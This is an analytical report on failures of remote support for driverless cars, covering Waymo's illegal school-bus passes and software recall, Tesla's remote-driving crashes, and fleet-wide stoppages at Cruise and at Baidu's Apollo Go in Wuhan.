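At about 7:55 a.m., the westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street. According to the NTSB, it was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and dry. The street has a 35 mph limit, two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic. Nothing divides the two directions, so Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop too.

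The Waymo, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, was heading east in the left through lane. It approached the bus from the opposite direction, with the turn lane and one westbound lane between them. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) incorrectly placed it behind the bus. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and up to that point it had done what the law requires.

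Three westbound cars passed the bus in the lane next to it. The stopped Waymo sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus during this stop, and five of them were not Waymo's. There was no crash.

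The car behind the Waymo may have stopped only because the Waymo was in its way. If so, the wrong answer released two vehicles.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The NTSB has established that the car stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant, received the answer "No" and drove off. The car very likely left because of that answer, but why the assistant gave it is still unknown.

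It is also unclear why the robotaxi asked its question. According to the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), the passing cars prompted it. The NTSB does not make that connection, and its wording leaves open whether the robotaxi asked before or after the first three cars passed. The NTSB also has not published the times of the request and the reply, which would show how long the assistant had to look.

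### What the assistant was asked and could see

To answer the prompt, the assistant has to judge both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" is correct for an ordinary bus or for a school bus with its signals off, so a mistaken "no" doesn't show which one the assistant misjudged. The assistant may also have been looking at a different vehicle, unless the screen clearly marked the one in question.

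Separate questions about the vehicle, its lights and its stop arms would make a remote assistant's mistake easier to notice. If the assistant called the vehicle a school bus and then said that its lights were off but its stop arms were out, the software could act on the contradiction. The extra questions would take a few more seconds, but a car that has stopped for a school bus can wait that long.

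It would also help if the assistant could answer "can't tell" and the car then stayed where it was. Neither the NTSB nor Waymo has said whether the assistant had that option. An assistant who has a poor view and can only answer yes or no has to guess. A mistaken no is the more dangerous error because it can send the car toward a child crossing the street, while a mistaken yes only holds the car until somebody corrects the answer or the bus leaves.

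The NTSB has not described what was on the screen in Novi. The following ways the view could have misled someone are inferences from the layout of the street. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so someone glancing quickly could have seen them unlit. A person who sees several cars drive past a bus may also conclude that the bus is not stopping traffic. The software might have drawn the same conclusion from the same cars, in which case the person checking it would have repeated its error.

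School Bus Fleet, citing the Austin television station KXAN, reported that Waymo was working with the school district on tests with buses to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. This fits the idea that the lights were hard to read, but the tests may have been meant for the car's software rather than for the assistants.

This answer came from one of the company's American centers, not from the Philippine centers that worried San Francisco's supervisors. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the American centers are in Arizona and Michigan.

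Haste may have contributed, since Waymo's assistants take only seconds to reply on average. The assistant could have watched the school bus for ten more seconds with almost no downside. Waymo has not said whether its assistants have time targets, or whether it tells them to take longer on some types of question.

### Two earlier wrong answers

Waymo had acknowledged harmful remote guidance at least twice before.

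In May 2021, Joel Johnson, a frequent Waymo passenger who filmed his rides, posted a video of a driverless minivan getting stuck in Chandler, Arizona. The van needed to turn right onto a road where construction cones closed off a lane, but it stopped and requested help. In a statement carried by The Verge and other outlets, Waymo said that a remote specialist had given incorrect guidance, which made it hard for the van to resume its route. The van then drove away from a roadside crew and got stuck again before the crew could take over, which they had to do to finish the trip.

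In the second case, a Waymo ran a red light in San Francisco in January 2024. Brad Templeton, who had once worked on Google's self-driving car project, reported in Forbes that March that Waymo blamed an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider entering the intersection lost control, apparently in reaction to the Waymo, then fell and slid. The moped did not hit the car, and Templeton knew of no reported injury.

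The Arizona guidance left a car stranded, which mainly blocked a road and gave the passenger a long wait. In San Francisco and Austin, the wrong input sent a car ahead where the law required it to wait, and other people had to avoid it. The San Francisco error had the worst known outcome of the three because someone fell. The Austin error could have had worse consequences because it put children on foot at risk.

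The errors also differ in how easily software could catch them. Cones are physical obstacles, which a car can detect and stop for, whatever a person advises. A red light and a stop arm are legal signals, which the car has to recognize from its camera images. The road past the Austin bus may have been clear of obstacles, in which case a check for a free path would have let the car go.

The cases in San Francisco and Austin call for a different safeguard that compares the human's answer with the signals the car has detected.

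### Should a person's answer release the car?

When the Waymo stopped on East Oltorf Street, its software had some evidence that a school bus was there. Nobody outside the investigation knows how certain that identification was. The car's question to remote assistance may mean that the identification was uncertain, but Waymo's cars also request confirmation when they could proceed without it.

How much the car should rely on the reply depends heavily on how confident its own software is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software is 90% sure from the cameras that a bus's signals are on, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly once in 50 times. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are on in 900 and off in 100. The assistants wrongly say "No" in 18 of the 900 cases and rightly say "No" in 98 of the 100. If the car acted on all 116 "No" answers, it would drive past a bus that is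 loading children in 18 of those cases, or about 16%.

If the software had been only 50% sure, the same assistants would say "No" 500 times in 1,000 stops and be wrong in 10 of them, or 2%. The assistants are equally reliable in both cases. A car that always obeys the answer would treat both cases the same, while a car that weighs the answer against its own evidence might go ahead in the second case but would stay put in the first.

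The calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the car's. When a truck blocks the view or the lights are hard to read, both are likely to be wrong at once, so even a careful weighing of their judgments produces too much confidence.

A simpler rule would let an assistant tell the car to stop or wait at any time, but not release it while its own sensors still detected flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. This would guard against a wrong "No" whenever the software detected the signals. But the software is sometimes wrong, which is why Waymo has assistants. A retired school bus parked at the curb with a broken stop arm could hold a car all day. Such cases would require an override, perhaps one that only a more senior employee could use after watching the scene for a minute.

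Waiting is much less of a problem at a school bus than at a dark traffic light. A school bus usually finishes loading and drives off, and the car can then go without anyone's permission. In the San Francisco blackout, the lights stayed dark for hours and the jams grew while cars waited. A rule that favors waiting can therefore be right for buses even though Waymo had to weaken a similar rule for dark signals.

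The ADS can reject advice, but it did not stop the car again as it passed the bus. The stop arms were still extended, and the car was only a lane or two away, probably with a better view of them than when it sent the question. The ADS may have failed to detect the arms, detected them but given the human answer more weight, or stopped checking for them after receiving that answer. The first problem would require better detection, and the other two a change in how the software treats human answers. The preliminary report does not state which occurred.

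A second assistant could help, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose an assistant wrongly answers "No" for one in 100 buses with active signals. If two assistants made errors independently and the car moved only when both answered "No", the error rate would drop to one in 10,000. But if half of the errors came from views that would fool anyone, such as a stop arm hidden behind a truck, the second assistant would repeat nearly all of those, and the rate would drop only to about one in 200. Having the second assistant look a few seconds later, when the truck has moved, would help more than having both look at the same moment.

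A second check would take more of the assistants' time, which the blackout showed to be limited. Only a "No" would need checking, since a "Yes" keeps the car where it is. The check could also be limited to scenes where a mistake is dangerous, such as those with school buses. During a surge in requests, the car could wait for the bus to leave.

None of these designs comes from the NTSB, which has not yet made recommendations. The Office of Senator Markey argued more generally that a car without a safety driver needs far more rigorous safeguards than a car with a person behind the wheel. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, proposed measures that would reduce how often cars need to ask a remote assistant about a school bus. He wrote that Waymo could put safety drivers in its cars or use bus-tracking apps to keep away from school buses, and that it should have clear criteria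 for suspending service when its cars keep breaking a traffic law. He wrote this before the NTSB disclosed the remote assistant's answer, so he was not judging the prompt.

### A software defect that looked the same

By January 12, Waymo had already recalled its software because cars were stopping for school buses and then driving past them. What happened on East Oltorf Street would have looked the same to a bystander, but Waymo gave a different cause for it.

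Waymo's cars are designed to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, which Waymo defines to include public buses and school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company said that a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

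Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. The first event it traced to the defect occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by November 17. Waymo filed the formal recall on December 10. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last for an event on November 14, and reported no collisions.

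The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. This addresses cases where the car detects the signals but proceeds anyway. It would not necessarily help when a person has just answered "No" to whether there is a bus with active signals, because the corrected rule would not apply if the software accepted that answer.

The recall report does not mention remote assistants. This is weak evidence about their role, because recall reports describe defects in vehicles and equipment. But the mechanism in the report could occur without a human mistake, and it fits well with Waymo's account of a sudden rise in events after a software release.

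The correction could even have made remote answers more important, because a car that no longer drives off by itself has more time to send a question and act on the reply. The update also changed how the cars behave around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not describe. Only Waymo and perhaps the investigators know whether its cars sent more questions about buses after November 17.

### The incidents after November 17

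In a letter to Waymo in late November 2025, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had written on November 5 that software updates were in place. The rollout began that day and took until November 17, so some of the cars may not have had the updates yet, and the five passes do not prove that the updates failed.

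Later cases are harder to explain that way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's count at 24 by mid-January, five more in roughly eight weeks that included the winter vacation. The rate had dropped, but the illegal passes continued. The NTSB mentions another pass on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one more on March 25, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

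On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, to assess whether an earlier recall had adequately fixed a defect. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The agency will also examine what caused those later incidents.

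That most of the incidents counted came after the fix does not show whether they became more or less frequent, because the later period was much longer. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the opening of the query. Even with long school vacations, the later period is several times longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 25 in 36 school weeks afterward, most would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. The actual numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks both the total and the number that came from Waymo as confidential, and lists only eight citations from the Austin district.

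The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the fix still counts against it, since a complete remedy should have left very few, however long the period. It also suggests that NHTSA's set of cases differs from the publicly known one. Austin had counted 19 passes by late November, most of them before the fix was complete, and only a handful of later ones have become public. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that haven't been made public, or it left out some of the early ones.

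Only one of the later incidents, the pass of January 12, has been publicly traced to a wrong answer by a remote assistant. No cause has been published for the incidents of January 14 and March 25, and NHTSA has attributed none of its cases to remote staff. Some of the other incidents may also have involved a wrong answer, but they could equally have resulted from an incomplete repair of the recalled defect or from cars that did not recognize a bus.

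NHTSA has asked Waymo for the evidence that would settle this. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, before the January incident, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or an assistant decides that a car may proceed despite the bus. For each incident without a human supervisor in the car, it asked when the system had requested remote help and sought all video of any remote assistance involved. A full reply would let investigators separate the incidents known at that date that involved a human answer from those that did not, but NHTSA would need the same records for later incidents.

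The letter also asked how many times each car had come across a stopped school bus, which would help settle a dispute about how Waymo compares with human drivers. When the company announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than people at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Austin's buses record thousands of violations a year, the vast majority by people, as they did on East Oltorf Street. But there are far more human drivers than Waymos on Austin's roads, so the raw counts don't show which group commits more violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

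### What Waymo has said and changed

Waymo has defended its general record around school buses more than it has discussed the answer from Novi. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that when the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. After the preliminary report came out in March, a spokesperson said the company appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain "a committed and collaborative party to the investigation".

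Waymo refused the Austin district's request to keep its cars away from schools at pickup and drop-off times. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo said in November, after NHTSA opened the recall query, that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. If so, that is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where bus cameras catch drivers who pass illegally. The lack of citations would mean less in Atlanta, where, as Koopman points out, reports have depended on someone seeing the car pass a bus illegally. The period since March also includes the summer vacation.

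The claim also doesn't show what improved. The cars may now recognize bus signals well enough to need no help, they may ask better questions, or the assistants may be answering more carefully. Wrong answers may also have always been rare, with none happening to coincide with a loading bus since. Telling these explanations apart would require the company's logs of questions and replies.

Waymo does not appear to have announced any change to the prompt's wording, its assistants' training or how its cars check their answers. The tests with the district's buses are the closest thing to a disclosed response, and they concern the lights. After the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, Waymo described its technical fixes within six weeks. It may have said less in this case because it is a formal party to the NTSB's investigation, and the agency restricts what parties may release while a case is open.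 Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, or between early 2027 and early 2028. The NTSB can then recommend changes to the prompt or to the checks on answers, but it cannot compel Waymo to make them.

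## Crashes with a remote person driving

After the wrong answer from Novi, the Waymo's software could still have stopped the car. But when a person drives a car remotely, the car directly carries out their mistakes, such as steering too far or accelerating too long. The main remaining protections are a cap on the car's speed, the remote driver correcting the mistake and, in some cars, an employee on board.

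Tesla has reported to NHTSA five crashes with a remote person driving, out of 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. None of the five cars carried a passenger, and only one crash caused a reported injury. The accounts come from Tesla, which kept its crash narratives confidential until May 2026. No investigator appears to have published a cause for any of the five crashes.

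### Two crashes with an employee on board

The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025, soon after the service opened there. The car had stopped on the right side of a street and did not continue, so the safety monitor, an employee who rides along to oversee the software, asked for support. The remote driver took over, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, adds that the turn took the car toward the opposite side of the street, and that the car did not need a tow. The monitor had a minor injury that did not require hospitalization. Tesla's narrative does not describe the damage to the car or the fence.

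The second crash, also in Austin, happened in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the car was driving straight along a street when the safety monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took over once the car had stopped, continued straight and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the front-left fender and tire. The monitor was the only person on board, and Tesla reported no injury.

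News reports differ on where the monitors sat. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seat, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel. The NHTSA record of the January crash lists a monitor as present but does not give the seat. A monitor behind the wheel could have braked as soon as the car headed for the fence, but one in the passenger seat could not have easily reached the brake pedal.

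The monitor could presumably have driven the car out of trouble, moving to the driver's seat if necessary. Tesla has not explained why it used a remote driver instead. It may have wanted practice for when nobody would be on board, since it began removing monitors from some cars on January 22, 2026.

### Three crashes in tight places

The next crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car stopped on a dead-end residential road. NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) doesn't state who asked for help. It mentions no safety monitor, so the request may have come from the car's software, or remote staff may have noticed the car themselves. The car went onto a grassy slope while leaving the dead end with remote support. The operator kept trying to recover it and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla reported unspecified property damage and no injury or tow.

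It is unclear whether the software or the remote operator was driving when the car left the road. Tesla says in its narrative that the ADS was "being supported remotely" at that point and calls the person a "remote assistance operator", so the software may have driven onto the slope while following advice. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* treats the whole episode as remote driving. The operator probably was driving at the moment of impact, because Tesla listed the driver as "Remote" and wrote that the operator made contact with the stump. But if the operator started driving only after the car was on the slope, the episode began as a failure of the advice or the software.

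Two more crashes followed in August, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). In Dallas, a car had stopped on a residential street with a concrete mixer truck close on its right and a parked SUV on its left. A remote driver took control, drove it forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, a remote driver hit a dumpster at about 1 mph while steering a car between it and a utility pole in an alley. Tesla reported only property damage in both cases, and its narratives, as Lambert relays them, do not mention who asked for help.

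Lambert writes that the five crashes follow the same pattern. In the full pattern, a car gets stuck, someone requests help, a remote driver takes over from a standstill, and the car hits something at low speed. Only the July 2025 narrative includes every step. In the January crash, the car was still moving when the monitor asked for help. The Houston and Dallas cars had stopped, but nobody has said who asked for help. The account of the Austin alley crash begins with the remote driver already in control, so it is unclear whether the car was stuck or Tesla had some other reason to drive it remotely.

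### What the narratives say about causes

The narratives describe what the car did and what it hit, but not why it crashed or what the remote driver saw or intended. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the two earlier Austin crashes raise questions about how much the remote driver can see, at what resolution and with what delay.

A poor view explains some of the crashes better than others. Tesla called the Houston stump "hidden", which suggests the remote driver did not see it in time, though someone standing on the slope might have missed it too. In Dallas and in the Austin alley, the remote driver had to judge gaps on both sides of the car from camera images, and an error of a few inches was enough to cause a crash. A fence and a construction barricade should be easier to see, but the January crash probably happened in the dark. NHTSA lists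 the time as 03:44, which in January is night in Austin whether the time is local or universal.

A remote driver also has no physical feel for the car, as Electrek points out. Someone in the driver's seat immediately feels a tire hit a curb or the car begin to tilt, but on a screen the same event may look like a small shift in the picture. This could have made the curb in July and the slope in Houston harder to notice, though it is unclear from the narratives whether it did.

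The faster a car is moving, the farther it travels during a delay. At 9 mph, with a delay of 300 milliseconds, the suggested danger level, a car travels about 4 feet before the remote driver sees where it was. At 0.4 mph, it travels about 2 inches. The brake command then takes more time to reach the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case delays, and Tesla gave neither.

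A delay in which the car travels four feet could turn a near miss into a collision with a barricade, but it would not explain why the remote driver was heading for the barricade at 9 mph. A longer delay, or video that froze for a second or two, would explain more. Remote driving needs a steady cellular connection, but the published narratives mention no interruption.

The handover may also have played a part, because Tesla's remote drivers may begin without having seen how the car got into its position. They would then have to work out from the screen what a driver who had just come down the street would already know, such as where the barricades stand. They do avoid the hardest kind of handover, in which a person suddenly has to control a fast-moving car, because they take over at or near a standstill. The narratives don't include how long the remote drivers looked before they moved the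 car, or how soon afterward it hit something.

The remote driver may also have lacked training or experience, especially since the service had been open for only weeks in July 2025. Turning across a street and up a curb into a fence looks more like a serious control error than a misjudged gap. But Tesla has not published how experienced the driver was, and a fault in the remote controls could have caused the same movement.

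The operator in the Houston crash may also have misjudged when to stop. Once the car was on the grass, the operator could have left it there and sent someone to check the ground, but instead kept driving and hit the stump.

It is also unclear whether the software could still brake for an obstacle while a person drove. Tesla marked the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five reports, according to Motorhead. That could mean the software was still checking for obstacles and failed to stop the car, or only that it had been driving shortly before. If it was still checking, Tesla would have to improve the software's braking as well as its remote driving. Tesla's remote session logs probably show which explanation is right for each crash.

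### The 10 mph limit

All five crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. Tesla disclosed the limit in March 2026, after the first two crashes, and has not said whether it was in force at the time of those two. If it was, the remote drivers were using most of the speed it allowed, and the limit worked as intended but did not prevent either collision.

The limit still reduces the harm, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times as much energy as one at 2 mph. But the crash at 8 mph injured someone inside the car, and a pedestrian between the car and the fence could have been hurt much more seriously.

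Since the letter, Tesla has reported no remotely driven crash above 2 mph. Tesla may have told its remote drivers to go more slowly, but the later crashes happened in places where hardly anyone would drive at 9 mph anyway. Tesla does not appear to have announced any change to the limit or its remote driving procedure.

A lower speed limit would add little time to short moves. Covering 100 feet takes about 7 seconds at 10 mph and 23 seconds at 3 mph. The extra 16 seconds would matter if the car had to cross a lane with oncoming traffic, but much less in an alley. A 3 mph limit would not have prevented the three latest crashes, which all happened below that speed. It would have made the first two gentler and given the remote drivers more time to correct their mistakes.

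### Why the crashes do not give a crash rate

Lambert correctly notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But the reports cover only crashes, so they omit any takeovers in which the remote driver freed the car without hitting anything. They therefore can't be used to measure how risky remote driving is.

The crash rate for remote driving cannot be calculated because Tesla has not published the number of remote drives, even in answer to Markey's questions. Five crashes would be a terrible rate of one in every 20 drives if Tesla's staff had driven cars remotely 100 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times, and no public information rules out either number.

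Even if the number of remote drives were known, five crashes would give only a rough rate. With 10,000 remote drives, for example, the observed rate would be one crash in 2,000 drives, but given chance variation, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 860.

Total fleet mileage is easier to find. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless cars at nearly 2 million miles through September, and three of the five crashes have happened since those cars began running in January. If all three involved the driverless fleet, that is about one crash with a remote person driving per 650,000 fleet miles. This rate depends on both how often cars need a remote driver and how well the remote driver performs, so Tesla could improve it by making its software get stuck less often, even if its remote drivers became no better.

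Comparing remote drivers' crash record with the software's would also be misleading, because remote drivers mostly take over cars that the software could not handle. The software has trouble in tight places too. In one of the 17 crashes that Electrek describes, a car backed into a wooden electrical pole at 1 mph after meeting a blocked alley. In another, a car caught its mirror on a parked tow truck at 4 mph. It would be fairer to compare remote drivers with employees who go to stuck cars and drive them out by hand, since both face the same tight places, but Tesla has not published figures for those employees either.

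### Whether to allow remote driving

Remote advice can move a car only if the car's software accepts it and can carry it out. When the software finds no path it considers safe, or has a fault, a remote assistant can do little more than call for a crew. A remote driver can still move the car, perhaps within a minute. A tap on a parked SUV at 0.4 mph does less harm than blocking a residential street for an hour, so the risk of a minor collision may be worth taking for the people stuck behind the car, particularly if they are in a fire engine.

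Motorhead counts more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, and none describes a remote driver at the controls. This is expected, since neither company lets its remote staff drive. The companies have avoided this type of crash, but they may have had to leave some cars in the road until a crew arrived, which the crash reports don't count.

Waymo's 2 mph tool for getting a stopped car out of a travel lane fits the Houston situation less closely than Electrek argues when it calls the match almost exact. The tool works only at fixed steering angles, and a car leaving a dead end may have to turn around. It avoids some of the risk of remote driving because it can do much less than a remote driver could.

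Remote driving is easiest to justify when an empty car is blocking a road and the nearest crew is far away. It is much harder to justify in the two highest-speed crashes. The July car was stopped at the side of the street, and each car had an employee on board who could probably have moved it, so remote driving added a risk of crashing and saved little or no waiting.

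## Fleets that lost contact with their support systems

Remote advice and remote driving both need a connection, and a fault in shared systems can disconnect much of a fleet at once. The failure of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, looks like such a case, though neither Baidu nor the Chinese authorities have published its cause.

### What a car keeps and what it loses

A driverless car has its sensors, driving software and brakes on board, so it can detect a pedestrian or stay in its lane without a connection. If the connection drops, remote assistants no longer receive the car's requests, and the company can't see where it is or whether it has stopped. The rider may also be unable to call support from the car if those calls use the same connection.

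A robotaxi can lose contact with its support system because the cellular network is overloaded or out of range, or because the company's servers fail while the network works normally. The car may be unable to tell which has happened, because in both cases it stops receiving replies.

In a typical design, the car and the server exchange short messages every second or so, and the software treats the connection as lost after several go unanswered. Designers have to choose a time limit that doesn't make the car stop in every underpass, as a two-second limit might, or let it drive for miles with nobody able to help, as a ten-minute limit could. Once the limit passes, the car ends its trip and tries to reach a minimal risk condition.

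In its best practice for remote assistance, AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, leaves the automated driving system (ADS) to bring the car to a safe stop. A car that loses its connection should therefore still be able to do this without a person's help.

For a single car that loses contact with its support system, stopping early at the curb is a reasonable precaution, even if the car can still drive. Sooner or later it will meet a scene it cannot classify, and no remote operator will be able to advise it. The company may also not want the car to carry a passenger who can't call for help.

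Stopping when contact is lost works badly as a precaution when a whole fleet does it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 500 cars has one chance in 1,000 of losing its connection in a given hour. If the losses are independent, the company can expect one car to lose contact every two hours and will practically never see 100 do so at once. But if all 500 rely on one server and it fails, they all lose contact together. Because they run the same software with the same time limit, they stop at about the same moment, wherever they are.

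Remote staff can't clear these cars because their tools depend on whatever has failed. This differs from the December 2025 blackout, in which the documented cause was a backlog of requests. The company has to send crews to retrieve the cars. If 20 crews each need 30 minutes to reach and move a car, 100 cars take two and a half hours, and the traffic jams around the cars slow the crews down. Restoring the connection may not free the cars at once if a person has to check each one before it sets off again.

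### Cruise's lost connections in San Francisco

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes on the evening of May 18, 2022, according to internal documents that WIRED described that July. The cars stopped in the street, and staff could not see where they were or talk to the riders. The same fault disabled the tool staff used to guide stopped cars to the side of the road. On the night of June 28, nearly 60 cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server.

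Outsiders had little chance of finding out how often this happened. The City & County of San Francisco's presentation to the state's Public Utilities Commission on August 7, 2023, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, showed that Cruise had redacted its figures on vehicle retrievals and response times in the public version of a federal filing. The city had collected almost 600 reports of incidents involving driverless cars across all companies, some lasting minutes and others hours, but the presentation doesn't give the number that involved a lost connection.

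On the night of August 11, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach neighborhood for roughly 15 minutes. Cruise blamed wireless congestion from a large event. The Outside Lands music festival was under way in Golden Gate Park, several miles to the west, so the explanation would be correct only if the crowd's phones slowed the network well beyond the park. That is possible, but no independent finding appears to have confirmed it.

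Congestion differs from a server failure because some messages still arrive, but late. A remote assistant watching delayed video may be advising on a scene that has already changed.

Cruise suspended its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Cruise never ran a large fleet again, so there is no later record to show whether it had solved the problem.

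### The evening of March 31 in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had probably begun stopping earlier. A woman surnamed Zhou told City News Service that she got into a car at about 8:30 and that it stopped more than ten minutes later. A man surnamed Lu said at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours.

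The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives 80 to 100, while Information Age reported hundreds. Neither names a source, so the officer's figure is the best available.

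It is unclear what share of the fleet the hundred stopped cars made up. Apollo Go later took hundreds of robotaxis off Wuhan's streets, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. The stopped cars could have been a minority of the fleet or nearly all the cars out at that hour.

Riders on elevated roads were in the most danger. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu's car stopped on a raised section of the Third Ring Road, with trucks passing on both sides. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Staying inside was also risky. Wang mentions online videos showing stopped robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended, and 凤凰网 refers to several such collisions. Police reported no injuries, and there appears to be no official count of the crashes.

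A video Lu took shows his calls being cut off automatically each time he dialed the number on the rear-seat screen. He eventually reached customer service on its ordinary hotline and was told that a specialist was coming. Nobody had come after nearly an hour, so he called the police. Officers arrived around 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver and took him off the elevated road. Zhou also waited a long time for someone to answer her call. She then waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came, until passing traffic police rescued her.

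Other accounts were similar. An unnamed rider, possibly Lu again, told 凤凰网 that the system cut off emergency calls and that it took more than 20 calls to the hotline before anyone answered (*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). A rider on the social media platform Rednote wrote that they started calling at 9 p.m. and were repeatedly told a specialist was on the way. After 10:30, the company canceled the trip while the rider was still on an overpass.

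The SOS line worked in at least one car. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a rider who read on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the rider pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within about 20 seconds, offered a refund and said it was fine to get out.

The agents may have had too many calls. If 100 riders each called 20 times, the center would have received 2,000 calls on an evening when it expected a handful of emergencies. The in-car calls may also have depended on the servers or the connection that had failed, which would explain why the ordinary hotline eventually worked for Lu when the screen did not. Both explanations could be true, and Baidu has not said what happened.

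A better phone line would have spared riders some fear but would not have moved many cars. Lu and Zhou both eventually reached an agent, then waited for a crew that was presumably busy elsewhere.

### What probably stopped the cars

The "system failure" in the police's preliminary statement could be a dead server, a broken network connection or faulty driving software.

The evidence for a communications fault comes mainly from what Apollo Go told its riders. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, it played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause, and the agent who answered the SOS call also mentioned a network fault. But the recorded message may have been a stock phrase, and the agents may not have known more than the riders, since one agent was unaware of any wider fault.

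Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that when many cars stop at once, a breakdown between the cars and the company's back-end systems is more likely than a failure of the driving software. This argument is good but not conclusive, because companies also send software updates and map data to many cars at once, and an error in either could stop them all.

Some details fit a fault in the driving software at least as well as a lost connection. The screen in the SOS caller's car showed a message that the driving system was abnormal, and the rider described a slightly jerky start before the car turned a corner and stopped. A lost connection alone wouldn't obviously make a car drive jerkily, though one rider's impression of a few seconds of driving is weak evidence.

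Riders used their own phones to call the hotline and the police from inside the stopped cars, so Wuhan's public cellular networks were working at least in part. If the cars stopped because they lost contact, the fault was probably in Baidu's servers, their connection to the outside world, or the particular data service the cars used.

Lu told Wang that his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. If so, the car could still drive more than an hour into the failure, and somebody or something at Apollo Go could reach it. This account is hard to reconcile with his remark to City News Service that the SOS system was useless, unless the system started working late in the evening.

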